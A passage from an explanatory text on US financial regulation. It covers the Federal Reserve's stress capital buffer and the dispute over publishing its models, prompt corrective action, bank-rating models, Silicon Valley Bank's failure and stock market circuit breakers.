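The Federal Reserve then made the exercise annual. Each large bank submitted a plan for its dividends and share buybacks, and supervisors projected its capital over nine quarters of severe recession. A bank failed this test if its ratio of common equity fell below 5% in the projection. Even if a bank passed, the Federal Reserve could make a *qualitative objection*, rejecting the plan because it found the bank's own planning inadequate. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan for this reason, although the bank's projected capital was above the minimum.

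From 2017 the Federal Reserve phased out the qualitative objection, saying that the banks' planning had improved. In March 2020 it adopted the *stress capital buffer*, which turned the remaining part of the review into a binding formula:

buffer = max(2.5%, c₀ − c₁ + d)

Here c₀ is the bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio at the start of the test, c₁ is its lowest projected ratio in the severe scenario, and d is four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum, and payout limits begin when the bank's actual ratio drops below the sum. The 2.5% floor equals the fixed buffer that the formula replaced.

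The rule generally covers firms with at least $100 billion in assets, so this example makes the earlier invented bank a hundred times larger. It now has $158 billion in assets, $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and $9 billion of CET1, so its CET1 ratio before any defaults is still 9%. It plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends. The Federal Reserve projects that in a severe recession the bank would earn $4.8 billion before losses and lose $8 billion on its loans. Before taxes and with risk-weighted assets unchanged, its capital falls by $3.2 billion. The other two columns show the results if the loan-loss model gives a higher or lower figure.

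| | Projection | Losses 10% higher | Losses 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses ($bn) | 8.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 5.8% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Fall plus dividends | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Payout limits begin below | 8.2% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Spare capital ($bn) | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |

The buffer depends on the difference between two large numbers, revenue and losses, so a small change in either has a large effect. If the loss model were 10% more pessimistic, the bank would have no spare capital. When losses are low enough, the floor applies and the model no longer affects the capital requirement, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

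The Federal Reserve soon went beyond its new formula. In June 2020, it decided that the scenario it had written before the Covid-19 pandemic was no longer enough. It suspended share buybacks by large banks and capped their dividends, regardless of their capital buffers. Officials had given up much of their discretion over individual banks' plans, but they could still override the formula's result in an emergency.

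### The case for opening the models

Until 2025 banks learned the scenario by mid-February and their results in June. The Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but withheld the complete equations and coefficients. Withholding them was easier to justify when the test was one part of a review. After 2020 the buffer had the legal force of a formula, but banks could not calculate the requirement in advance, which is the main advantage of having a formula.

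On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios, citing changes in administrative law. Banking and business groups, including the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League, sued the next day. They argued that models and scenarios that set a bank's capital are binding rules, and that an agency must publish draft rules and consider comments before applying them. According to Hintze (2026), writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, they also complained that opaque models led to volatile and sometimes unjust results.

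The results changed a good deal, with the banks' combined CET1 ratio projected to fall by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and 1.6 in the 2026 test. Part of a change like that reflects new scenarios or real changes in the banks' business, but a bank that can't see the model can't tell how much. It also can't plan a ten-year loan around a capital charge that may be quite different next summer.

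In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), a supporter of disclosure argued that openness would give people confidence in the test's fairness, and that public comments would help the board improve its models and scenarios. Outsiders sometimes find errors that insiders overlooked, as Frame and colleagues' work on OFHEO shows.

### The case for keeping them closed

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) predicted that disclosure would turn the stress test into an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". Barr, who had been the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision until February 2025, expected projections to become too optimistic because the Federal Reserve would choose less conservative models and banks would game them.

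The second danger is that banks will shift toward loans whose losses the model underestimates. Suppose the published model puts losses in a severe recession at 12% on hotel loans and 8% on warehouse loans, although both would really lose 12%. If the scaled-up bank moves $10 billion from hotels to warehouses, its projected losses fall by $0.4 billion and its buffer by 0.4 percentage points, but it is as risky as before. If several large banks do the same, they all become exposed to the same misjudged loans. The Federal Reserve cited this risk in 2019 as a reason for withholding its full models.

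Supporters of disclosure want banks to use the same information. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the main proposal, argues that firms would better understand the capital requirements that come with expanding different lines of business. An outsider can't tell whether a bank avoids hotel loans because they are riskier or because the model overrates their risk. Disclosure makes both responses easier, and the balance between them depends on how accurate the model is for each kind of loan and how fast the supervisor corrects the model's mistakes.

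No one has yet measured how banks respond to fully published supervisory models that set their requirements. The German banks' biased estimates show that the incentive is strong, but a bank can't bias estimates that the Federal Reserve makes. It can still change what it holds, as banks did with highly rated mortgage securities before 2008. A stress test is harder to exploit than a table of risk weights because its scenario changes every year, though banks now see a draft of the scenario too.

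OFHEO's history gives better support to Barr's worry that the models will stop being updated. The Federal Reserve is a much stronger agency because it doesn't depend on annual appropriations from Congress, and nothing in its plan requires it to keep old coefficients. But every important change must now go through a public procedure, and the banks have large sums at stake. They will write detailed comments against changes that raise their capital requirements, and can sue if they lose. Depositors and taxpayers would benefit from more cautious models but seldom comment on their technical details.

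Barr favours resolving the conflict by making the tests nonbinding and raising minimum capital requirements instead, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The stress test would then be advisory, so supervisors could keep it confidential, change it freely and try unusual scenarios without a lawsuit over each one. However, a higher fixed minimum treats banks with safe loans and banks with risky loans more alike, which is also critics' objection to the output floor. Banks would also have to accept a permanent increase in minimum requirements in exchange for a less intrusive test, a trade they have not asked for.

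### From the proposals to the final rules

The Federal Reserve addressed volatility first, proposing in April 2025 to base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its two latest stress tests. Barr cast the only vote against the proposal, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Banks with simpler businesses, which take the test only every other year, would keep using a single result unless they volunteered for an extra test.

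In October the Federal Reserve published the models and a plan to release full documentation every year and invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to a model. It also proposed to put more of its scenario design into public guides, so that officials would have less freedom to choose the path of each variable. The board approved the package by six votes to one, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). The Federal Reserve also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations. That would come closest to OFHEO's arrangement, because the Federal Reserve would then have to change the rule to change a model.

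On 4 February 2026 the board voted to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that the public had commented on. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that waiting would allow the staff to correct any deficiencies in the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, replied that he had opposed public comment on the models because it would cause the tests "to stagnate", and that this was already happening. He wanted buffers based on the banks' latest risks.

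The annual test took place in June, but its results did not change any bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve used largely the same models as in 2025 because the new ones were still open for public comment. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices fall 39% and share prices fall 58%. The 32 banks lose nearly $708 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum.

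That fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in recent years, although projected loan losses had grown. Banks had lent about 10% more during 2025, much of it on credit cards and to businesses. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the banks' interest income had also risen, and that its current models project higher income in a recession when recent income is strong. This is sensible only if strong income in good years carries over into a crisis. The small fall complicates Barr's objection, because buffers based on the June results would probably have been lower on average than the old ones he wanted to replace.

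The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) finds a larger problem in the scenarios. When unemployment rises in the Federal Reserve's test, interest rates always fall. The test therefore never includes a recession in which inflation keeps rates high, depositors leave for better returns, and banks have to sell bonds at a loss. High rates make banks look stronger because the test counts the income they bring but only part of the resulting fall in bond values. Some large banks, however, must include gains and losses on bonds that they may sell, and smaller gains of this kind did reduce projected capital in 2026. OFHEO's test had the same basic problem as the Federal Reserve's, because scenarios based on past downturns can miss a new kind of crisis. OFHEO took its scenario from a regional slump of the 1980s, and the Federal Reserve takes its own mainly from American recessions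 since the Second World War.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in April 2026, opponents of the reform in Congress urged the Federal Reserve to rescind its proposals and overhaul its models before the 2027 test. They argued that big banks had long wanted weaker tests so they could pay out more capital.

The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They differ little from the proposals. The public will comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count. The two-year average starts in 2028, so that it includes only models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility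 of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level, according to Bao Yilong (2026) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

A reduction of that size is about what averaging alone would produce if results varied randomly. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a bank's results in three successive years. Without averaging, the latest change in its requirement is x₃ − x₂. With averaging it is

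(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If yearly results are independent and equally variable, averaging the latest two typically halves the yearly change, because the average moves by only half the difference between the new result and the one it replaces. If the results follow a trend, averaging does not reduce the yearly change. For example, if the projected fall in capital rises from 3% to 4% to 5%, the average also rises by one point a year but stays half a point below the latest result. The Levy Economics Institute objects to averaging for this reason, although it considers the test itself the main weakness. While projected falls are shrinking, the average keeps requirements slightly higher than the latest test would, but once risks begin to grow, requirements will lag behind them.

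Barr voted against the final rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel is a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. He thinks the Federal Reserve should stop setting capital with an increasingly hollow exercise and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections.

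The banking groups got most of what they had sued for. The Chinese financial news site CFi.cn (2026) reports that they decided in early December 2026 to withdraw the lawsuit, noting that the Federal Reserve now discloses its models' factors, equations, variables and coefficients before each test. They are still asking for changes to the model that projects fees and other income besides interest, including credit card rewards and earnings from investment banking and wealth management. The Federal Reserve had opened a 60-day consultation on that model when it issued the final rules.

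## Failing banks: numerical triggers and crisis exceptions

Capital requirements make bank failures rarer, but some banks fail anyway. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and pays any part of the insured amount that a failed bank's assets do not cover. The cost to its insurance fund depends heavily on how soon the authorities close a weak bank. Until 1991, they decided when to do so case by case. Since then, the law has required specific steps as a bank's capital falls.

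### The savings and loan losses

In the 1980s, many banks failed, as did hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. The crisis cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Regulators had let many insolvent institutions stay open for years, hoping they would recover. Some politicians encouraged this. In 1987, five senators met regulators about Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose owner had raised money for them. The government seized Lincoln two years later, and its failure cost taxpayers more than $2 billion.

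Delay is expensive for the deposit insurer because the owners of an insolvent bank have nothing left to lose. Suppose a bank owes insured depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If regulators close it now, the insurer loses $5 million. If they leave it open, the owners can put the money into a property venture with an even chance of raising the assets to $115 million or cutting them to $65 million. The venture loses money on average, but the owners keep $15 million if it succeeds, while the insurer covers a $35 million shortfall if it fails, so the insurer's expected loss rises to $17.5 million.

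The GAO, Congress's auditor, also found that regulators were slow to use the powers they had. Its *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that had difficulty meeting capital standards. In about half of the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with bankers. The GAO concluded that they could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 cases, and it recommended a "tripwire system" that would require them to act.

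### The law of 1991

Congress created such a system that year in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. The system, called *prompt corrective action*, sorts banks into five categories by capital. The table gives two of the ratios regulators use, the total capital ratio and the leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights.

| Category | Total capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
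|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Plan to restore capital, limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Usually an order to raise capital or find a buyer, limits on executive pay |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Closure, normally within 90 days |

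A bank must meet every ratio to count as adequately capitalized. The invented bank whose CET1 ratio fell to 5% has $63 million of tier 1 capital left and $1,538 million of assets. Its leverage ratio is 4.1%, so it is still adequately capitalized. Losing another $2 million would make it undercapitalized. If it lost another $33 million instead, its tangible equity would fall to 2% of assets, and regulators would normally have to close it even though its accounts still showed $30 million of capital. The 2% trigger is meant to ensure that the owners' money absorbs losses before the insurer's does.

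Regulators keep some discretion. They can extend the 90 days if they document why another course would better protect the insurance fund. They can also treat a bank as if it were in a lower category because of unsafe practices, after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A separate part of the law, which regulators have seldom used, covers management, pay and loan quality and lets them choose whether to demand a plan from the bank.

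The law also requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in whichever way costs the insurance fund least. It may pay off the insured depositors and sell the assets, or pay another bank to take over some or all of the business. Suppose protecting only insured depositors would cost $200 million, and a sale that also protected everyone else would cost $260 million. The FDIC has to choose the first, and depositors with more than the insured amount lose money. Before 1991, it only had to show that a rescue was cheaper than liquidation, and its board could waive that requirement by finding the bank essential to its community.

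### An exception that is hard to use

Kydland and Prescott had allowed for emergencies without saying who would declare one, but the 1991 law specifies who decides. The FDIC can spend more than the cheapest method requires only if two-thirds of its board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it in writing and the Treasury secretary approves it after consulting the president. The secretary must find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the exception would reduce the harm. GAO reviews every use of the exception, and the FDIC recovers the losses through a special charge on banks.

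Congress deliberately made this override, the *systemic risk exception*, hard to use. A banker who wants a rescue has to win over two boards, the Treasury and the White House, and each official's decision is on record. This difficulty should also make large depositors more careful before a crisis. Like Kydland and Prescott's builders on the flood plain, they have little reason for caution if they expect a rescue.

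Officials first used the exception in September 2008, when they approved it for a planned sale of Wachovia, a large bank. Another buyer then took over Wachovia without their help. In October they used the exception to guarantee new debt of banks in general, a broad reading of a provision about the cost of resolving individual banks. They soon approved it for Citigroup too. In 2010 Congress narrowed the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over.

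### Models that predict examiners' ratings

The capital triggers act late, so supervisors also try to predict which banks will get into trouble. Examiners visit each American bank every 12 to 18 months and grade its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The overall grade, called the CAMELS rating after these initials, runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Supervisors watch banks rated 3 or worse much more closely. Between visits, they use statistical models to estimate what a bank's next rating would be.

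*Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?* (Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan, 2002) describes the two models in SEER, the Federal Reserve's system. The first estimates the probability that a bank will fail, or that its tangible capital will fall below 2% of assets, within two years. At the time of the study, its coefficients still came from data ending in 1991. Too few banks had failed since then to estimate a new model, which was a better reason than OFHEO had for leaving its mortgage model unchanged. The second model, which staff re-estimate every quarter, computes a "shadow" CAMELS rating.

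The FDIC built a similar system called SCOR in the late 1990s. It uses 12 figures from banks' quarterly reports, including equity, overdue loans and liquid assets, each as a percentage of total assets. The staff estimate how last year's figures were related to the ratings examiners later gave, and apply the same relationship to the latest figures. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a bank with a 36.5% chance of being rated 3, a 4.9% chance of a 4 and a 0.4% chance of a 5. If the bank is now rated 2, its chance of a downgrade to 3 or worse is the sum of these, 41.8%.

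The FDIC flagged any bank whose estimated chance of a rating downgrade reached 35%. It chose that threshold because its case managers could review only a limited number of banks, and it could raise the threshold if a recession produced too many flags. A case manager reviewed each flagged bank and then decided whether to do anything more, such as sending examiners.

Collier and colleagues reported that forecasts 16 to 18 months ahead were at least seven times better than a random guess. *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?* tested similar models on small national banks, treating the 500 riskiest in each period as flagged. In general, the models still missed about a third of the banks that examiners later downgraded and flagged about a third of the others, and these error rates held even for forecasts that ran into 2010.

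Those error rates are acceptable for planning examinations but far too high for closing banks, because closing a sound bank by mistake destroys it, whereas an unneeded review only wastes some staff time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 well-rated banks are heading for a downgrade. A model that misclassifies one-third of each group would flag 33 of the 50 and 317 of the other 950, so about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

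Newer methods have made little difference. In *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019) tested five machine learning models on ratings from 1984 to 2015 and concluded that the standard statistical model performed close enough to them to be adequate. The data may limit all these models, because they learn from examiners' past ratings. Collier and colleagues compare this to an attempt to "read examiners' minds", and the forecasts are also likely to miss risks that examiners overlook.

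### Whether the triggers cut losses

The first severe test of prompt corrective action came after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed in that period, and every failure cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalized, with a median loss of 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that hitting the triggers before failing reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

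If regulators close a bank while its capital is still 2% of its assets, the deposit insurance fund should lose little or nothing. A loss of more than a quarter of assets means the assets were worth far less than the accounts showed. Banks are slow to recognize losses on bad loans, and their reported capital doesn't fall until they recognize them. Nearly half of the 270 banks were undercapitalized for two quarters or less before they failed, and 39 were already critically undercapitalized when they first set off a trigger.

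Supervisors had usually seen the trouble much earlier. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onward, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and mid-2009 and for which GAO had records of enforcement, 28% faced no enforcement action until their last 90 days. The share fell to about 8% for later failures. The triggers took effect too late, and regulators often did not use their discretion to act sooner.

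GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as one for bad loans. In early 2008, seriously overdue loans and seized property made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.3% at similar healthy banks. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 also wanted to change the system.

Regulators replied that the triggers had benefits that GAO's comparison could not measure. Banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which may have kept some from failing. The 90-day limit gives potential buyers time to examine the books, which the FDIC says leads to higher bids. The limit also helps state officials who are under pressure to keep a local bank open. These points are reasonable, because comparing failed banks only with each other leaves out every failure that the triggers prevented. The regulators also said that nobody had designed the system for a collapse as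 sudden as that of 2008. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by inspectors general, blamed both the downturn and the reliance on capital. This defence is weaker, because an insurance fund needs protection most in a severe crisis.

Later work mostly supports acting on bad loans sooner. In *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016), Kupiec favours a ratio that compares a bank's bad assets with its means of covering them. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White applied a similar measure to more than 400 banks that failed between 2007 and 2014. They estimated in 2017 that closing the banks earlier would have saved up to $18.5 billion, more than a third of what the failures cost. But their sample contains only banks that failed, and an earlier trigger would also close some that could have recovered. Few banks in GAO's sample did recover. Of the 299 undercapitalized banks that did not fail during the period,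 about 30 returned to good condition, 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and the rest were still in trouble.

Regulators raised some of the capital thresholds in 2015 but did not add a trigger based on anything other than capital.

### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

The triggers applied only to insured banks, so they did not cover the firms that most alarmed investors in 2008. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks, and American International Group (AIG) was an insurer. The Federal Reserve had no formula for deciding which firms would get a loan. It could lend to almost any firm in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five governors agreed and it considered the collateral good enough.

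In March 2008, Bear Stearns ran out of cash within days. The Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion against Bear Stearns's mortgage assets so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the firm. Lehman Brothers found no buyer, received no rescue loan, and filed for bankruptcy on 15 September with more than $600 billion of assets. The next day, the Federal Reserve offered to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company.

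Officials said that AIG had valuable insurance businesses to pledge, while Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan large enough to save it, so lending to Lehman would have been illegal. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the records and argued in a 2018 book that Lehman did have enough collateral and that officials had not seriously examined the question at the time. The officials dispute this. Either way, creditors could not have known in advance which firms the government would save, and after seeing the rescue of Bear Stearns, many expected one for Lehman.

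A capital trigger would have done little better. Days before its bankruptcy, Lehman reported a tier 1 capital ratio of about 11%, far above the minimum for a bank. The government also made money on the two rescues, because the Federal Reserve eventually recovered both loans with interest.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took away the Federal Reserve's power to lend to a single failing firm. An emergency lending programme must now be open to a broad group of firms, exclude insolvent ones and have the Treasury secretary's approval. The Federal Reserve later defined "broad" as at least five eligible borrowers. The government can wind up a large financial firm that is not a bank through a special procedure, with votes much like those for the systemic risk exception. Bernanke and the two Treasury secretaries of the crisis, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, have argued that such limits will make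 it harder to stop the next panic.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its deposits grew rapidly when investment in start-ups surged during the pandemic, and it invested much of the money in long-term government and mortgage bonds. Interest rates then rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December, and the bonds lost value. About 94% of the deposits were above the insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

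At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank was in the top regulatory category, "well capitalized", with total capital of about 16% of risk-weighted assets against a required 10%. But a bank may value a bond at cost if it intends to hold it until maturity, and Silicon Valley Bank had $15.2 billion of unrecognized losses on such bonds. Subtracting those losses from its equity of $15.5 billion, ignoring taxes, leaves $0.3 billion, or about 0.15% of its assets. A trigger set at 2% of assets and based on market prices would have closed the bank months before the run.

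Such a trigger would have a serious drawback, though. When interest rates rise, deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds as long as the depositors stay. Many banks had large unrecognized losses in 2022 and survived. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not stay:

- **Wednesday, 8 March 2023.** Just after the stock market closed at 4 p.m. in New York, the bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The legal document with the terms came out only the next morning, according to Semafor's *SVB board bickering wasted crucial time before collapse*.
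- **Thursday, 9 March.** Worried customers, many of whom knew one another, spread the alarm on social media. Barr testified that the outflow began in the afternoon and that by evening the Federal Reserve had learned it exceeded $42 billion (Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days*). At the close of business the bank's cash balance was minus $958 million, Fortune (2023) reported from the state regulator's order.
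- **Friday, 10 March.** Customers had asked for another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay. California's regulator closed it that morning and put the FDIC in charge. The FDIC at first promised full and prompt access only to insured deposits.
- **Sunday, 12 March.** The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the systemic risk exception, and Janet Yellen, by then Treasury secretary, approved it after consulting President Biden. At 6:15 p.m. in Washington they announced that all depositors would have their money on Monday. The exception also covered Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day.

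Withdrawal requests over the two days came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days. Less than two days passed between the announcement and the closure, so there was no time to start a process that allows 90 days after capital reaches 2%.

The Federal Reserve also set up an emergency programme that lent to banks for up to a year against government bonds, which it counted at face value even if their market price was much lower (MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023)). The programme was open to all eligible banks, as the 2010 law required.

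Officials therefore completed the exception's difficult procedure in only a weekend. The procedure put named officials on record and made other banks pay for the rescue of large depositors, but it did not prevent that rescue. In May 2023, the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund $16.1 billion. Yellen told senators that large depositors elsewhere would get the same protection only if the same officials again found a danger to the whole system. Depositors may still reasonably expect the officials to find one.

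### Faulty models and slow supervisors

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision covers events only up to 8 March, so it does not assess the use of the exception (Federal Reserve, 2023). Its evidence and the inspector general's show problems with both the models and the people using them.

Silicon Valley Bank's models were poor, and its managers made them worse by changing the assumptions when the results were bad, an example of Goodhart's law. In April 2022, when the bank's interest-rate risk was above its internal limit, they changed the model's assumption about how long deposits would stay, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. They also switched to milder assumptions after the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding, according to the Federal Reserve.

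Supervisors also had bad measures of how stable a bank's funding was. One common ratio counted all deposits as stable except brokered deposits and large fixed-term deposits. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's funding was in large accounts that customers could empty at any time. The ratio counted these as stable, so the bank looked safe by this measure. SEER's measure of unstable funding, as Gilbert and colleagues describe it, likewise covered only large fixed-term deposits.

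Another model, called BETR, recommended how many hours examiners should spend on each risk. For 2019 it recommended 4,870 hours for Silicon Valley Bank, including 3,920 for credit and only 50 for liquidity. The Federal Reserve had developed BETR for banks with less than $10 billion of assets and had never tested it on larger ones. Silicon Valley Bank had almost $70 billion. Examiners departed from the recommendation and spent 7,919 hours in total. But one called the hours "a detrimental handcuff", and some told the Federal Reserve OIG that they had to accept the model's output, even though the written guidance instructed them to adjust its risk classification when they knew better.

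Other tools did flag the risks at Silicon Valley Bank. In June 2022, nine months before the run, the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff listed it among the banks with the largest unrecognized losses relative to their capital. They warned that such banks might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors left, and put the bank's parent company on a watch list because a downgrade looked likely. But in August, the examiners wrote that the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds reduced its risk, and they lowered its liquidity rating only from "strong" to "satisfactory".

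The examiners were slow even when they recognized a problem. In 2021 a new team proposed to downgrade the bank's liquidity rating, but officials delayed the ratings for six months to gather more evidence, partly because other examiners had rated the bank well four months earlier. Staff later spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, but the bank failed before they delivered it. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve calls its own approach "too deliberative".

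Slow action did more damage than bad models, since the most important warning was correct and arrived in time for the bank to raise capital or sell bonds. The models still mattered, because reassuring ratios and ratings made waiting easier to justify. The surveillance work also did not consider how fast depositors might leave, according to the Federal Reserve, so nobody reading it would have known how little time was left once a run began.

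The Federal Reserve also blames a 2018 law and its own later decisions for weakening the rules and discouraging examiners from acting. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to correct the shortfall. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes this and puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid rate increases. The Federal Reserve concedes that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank.

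### The ratings proposal of 2026

The council that coordinates US bank examinations has proposed ending the special weight given to the management grade in the overall CAMELS rating, and generally requiring examiners to show a link to the bank's finances before they downgrade it for poor management (Starling Insights' *How US Bank Examination is Changing*, 2026). Examiners would also stop grading managers on how they respond to supervisors' recommendations, according to the news site Dodd Frank Update.

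The proposal would tie ratings more closely to measurable financial risk and leave examiners less room for judgement, a change bankers have long wanted. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, examiners noticed weak management before they took the financial danger seriously. When they finally lowered the bank's overall rating to 3 in August 2022, management was the only component they graded that low. They still rated capital, earnings and liquidity as satisfactory.

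## Stock market circuit breakers: halts ordered by a number

Silicon Valley Bank failed because its depositors all tried to withdraw their money at once. Stock markets can have similar runs, in which investors sell because others are selling and prices spiral down. A *circuit breaker* stops trading once prices have moved by a set amount. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call it the standard regulatory tool against such runs.

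American circuit breakers date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. Trading broke down in places, and the next day the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended trading in share index futures at short notice. On the day of the crash, news services quoted David Ruder, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as saying that he might talk to the New York Stock Exchange about a very brief halt. Discussing a halt in public was risky because it gave anyone who heard about it a reason to sell before the exchange closed.

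A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady concluded that a severe crash would stop trading with or without a plan, and it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A halt triggered by a preset number can take effect within a second, and investors know beforehand what will cause it. If officials made the decision, they would have to confer first, while rumours spread. The SEC approved the first triggers in October 1988.

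### How a halt works

The present rules date from 2012 and use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, the triggers are:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

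The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, describes how a halt works. From 9:30 a.m. a computer checks the index every second. When the index is down 7%, the computer sends a message to the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. No official has to approve the halt. Investors can generally still send and cancel orders, which wait in a queue. After 15 minutes, each share's main exchange reopens it with an auction that finds a single price for the waiting orders, though the price can keep falling after that.

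In 2020, CME staff still halted index futures trading manually, after hearing of the stock market halt on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

Individual companies' shares have their own limits, called *price bands*. The LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how they work. For most of the day, a large company's shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares. If the average is $25, a large company's shares may trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares on offer or withdraw the offer. Otherwise trading in that share pauses for five minutes. In 2025 shares reached this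 state 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 a day.

People can still halt trading when no price trigger has been reached. An exchange can halt trading in a share while the company announces important news, and the SEC can suspend all trading for up to 90 days unless the president objects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the exchanges stayed closed for four trading days, a closure that no price trigger could have caused.

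### Too low in 1997, too high in 2010

The 1988 triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19% of the index. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage of it. By the time the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, a 250-point fall was less than 4%.

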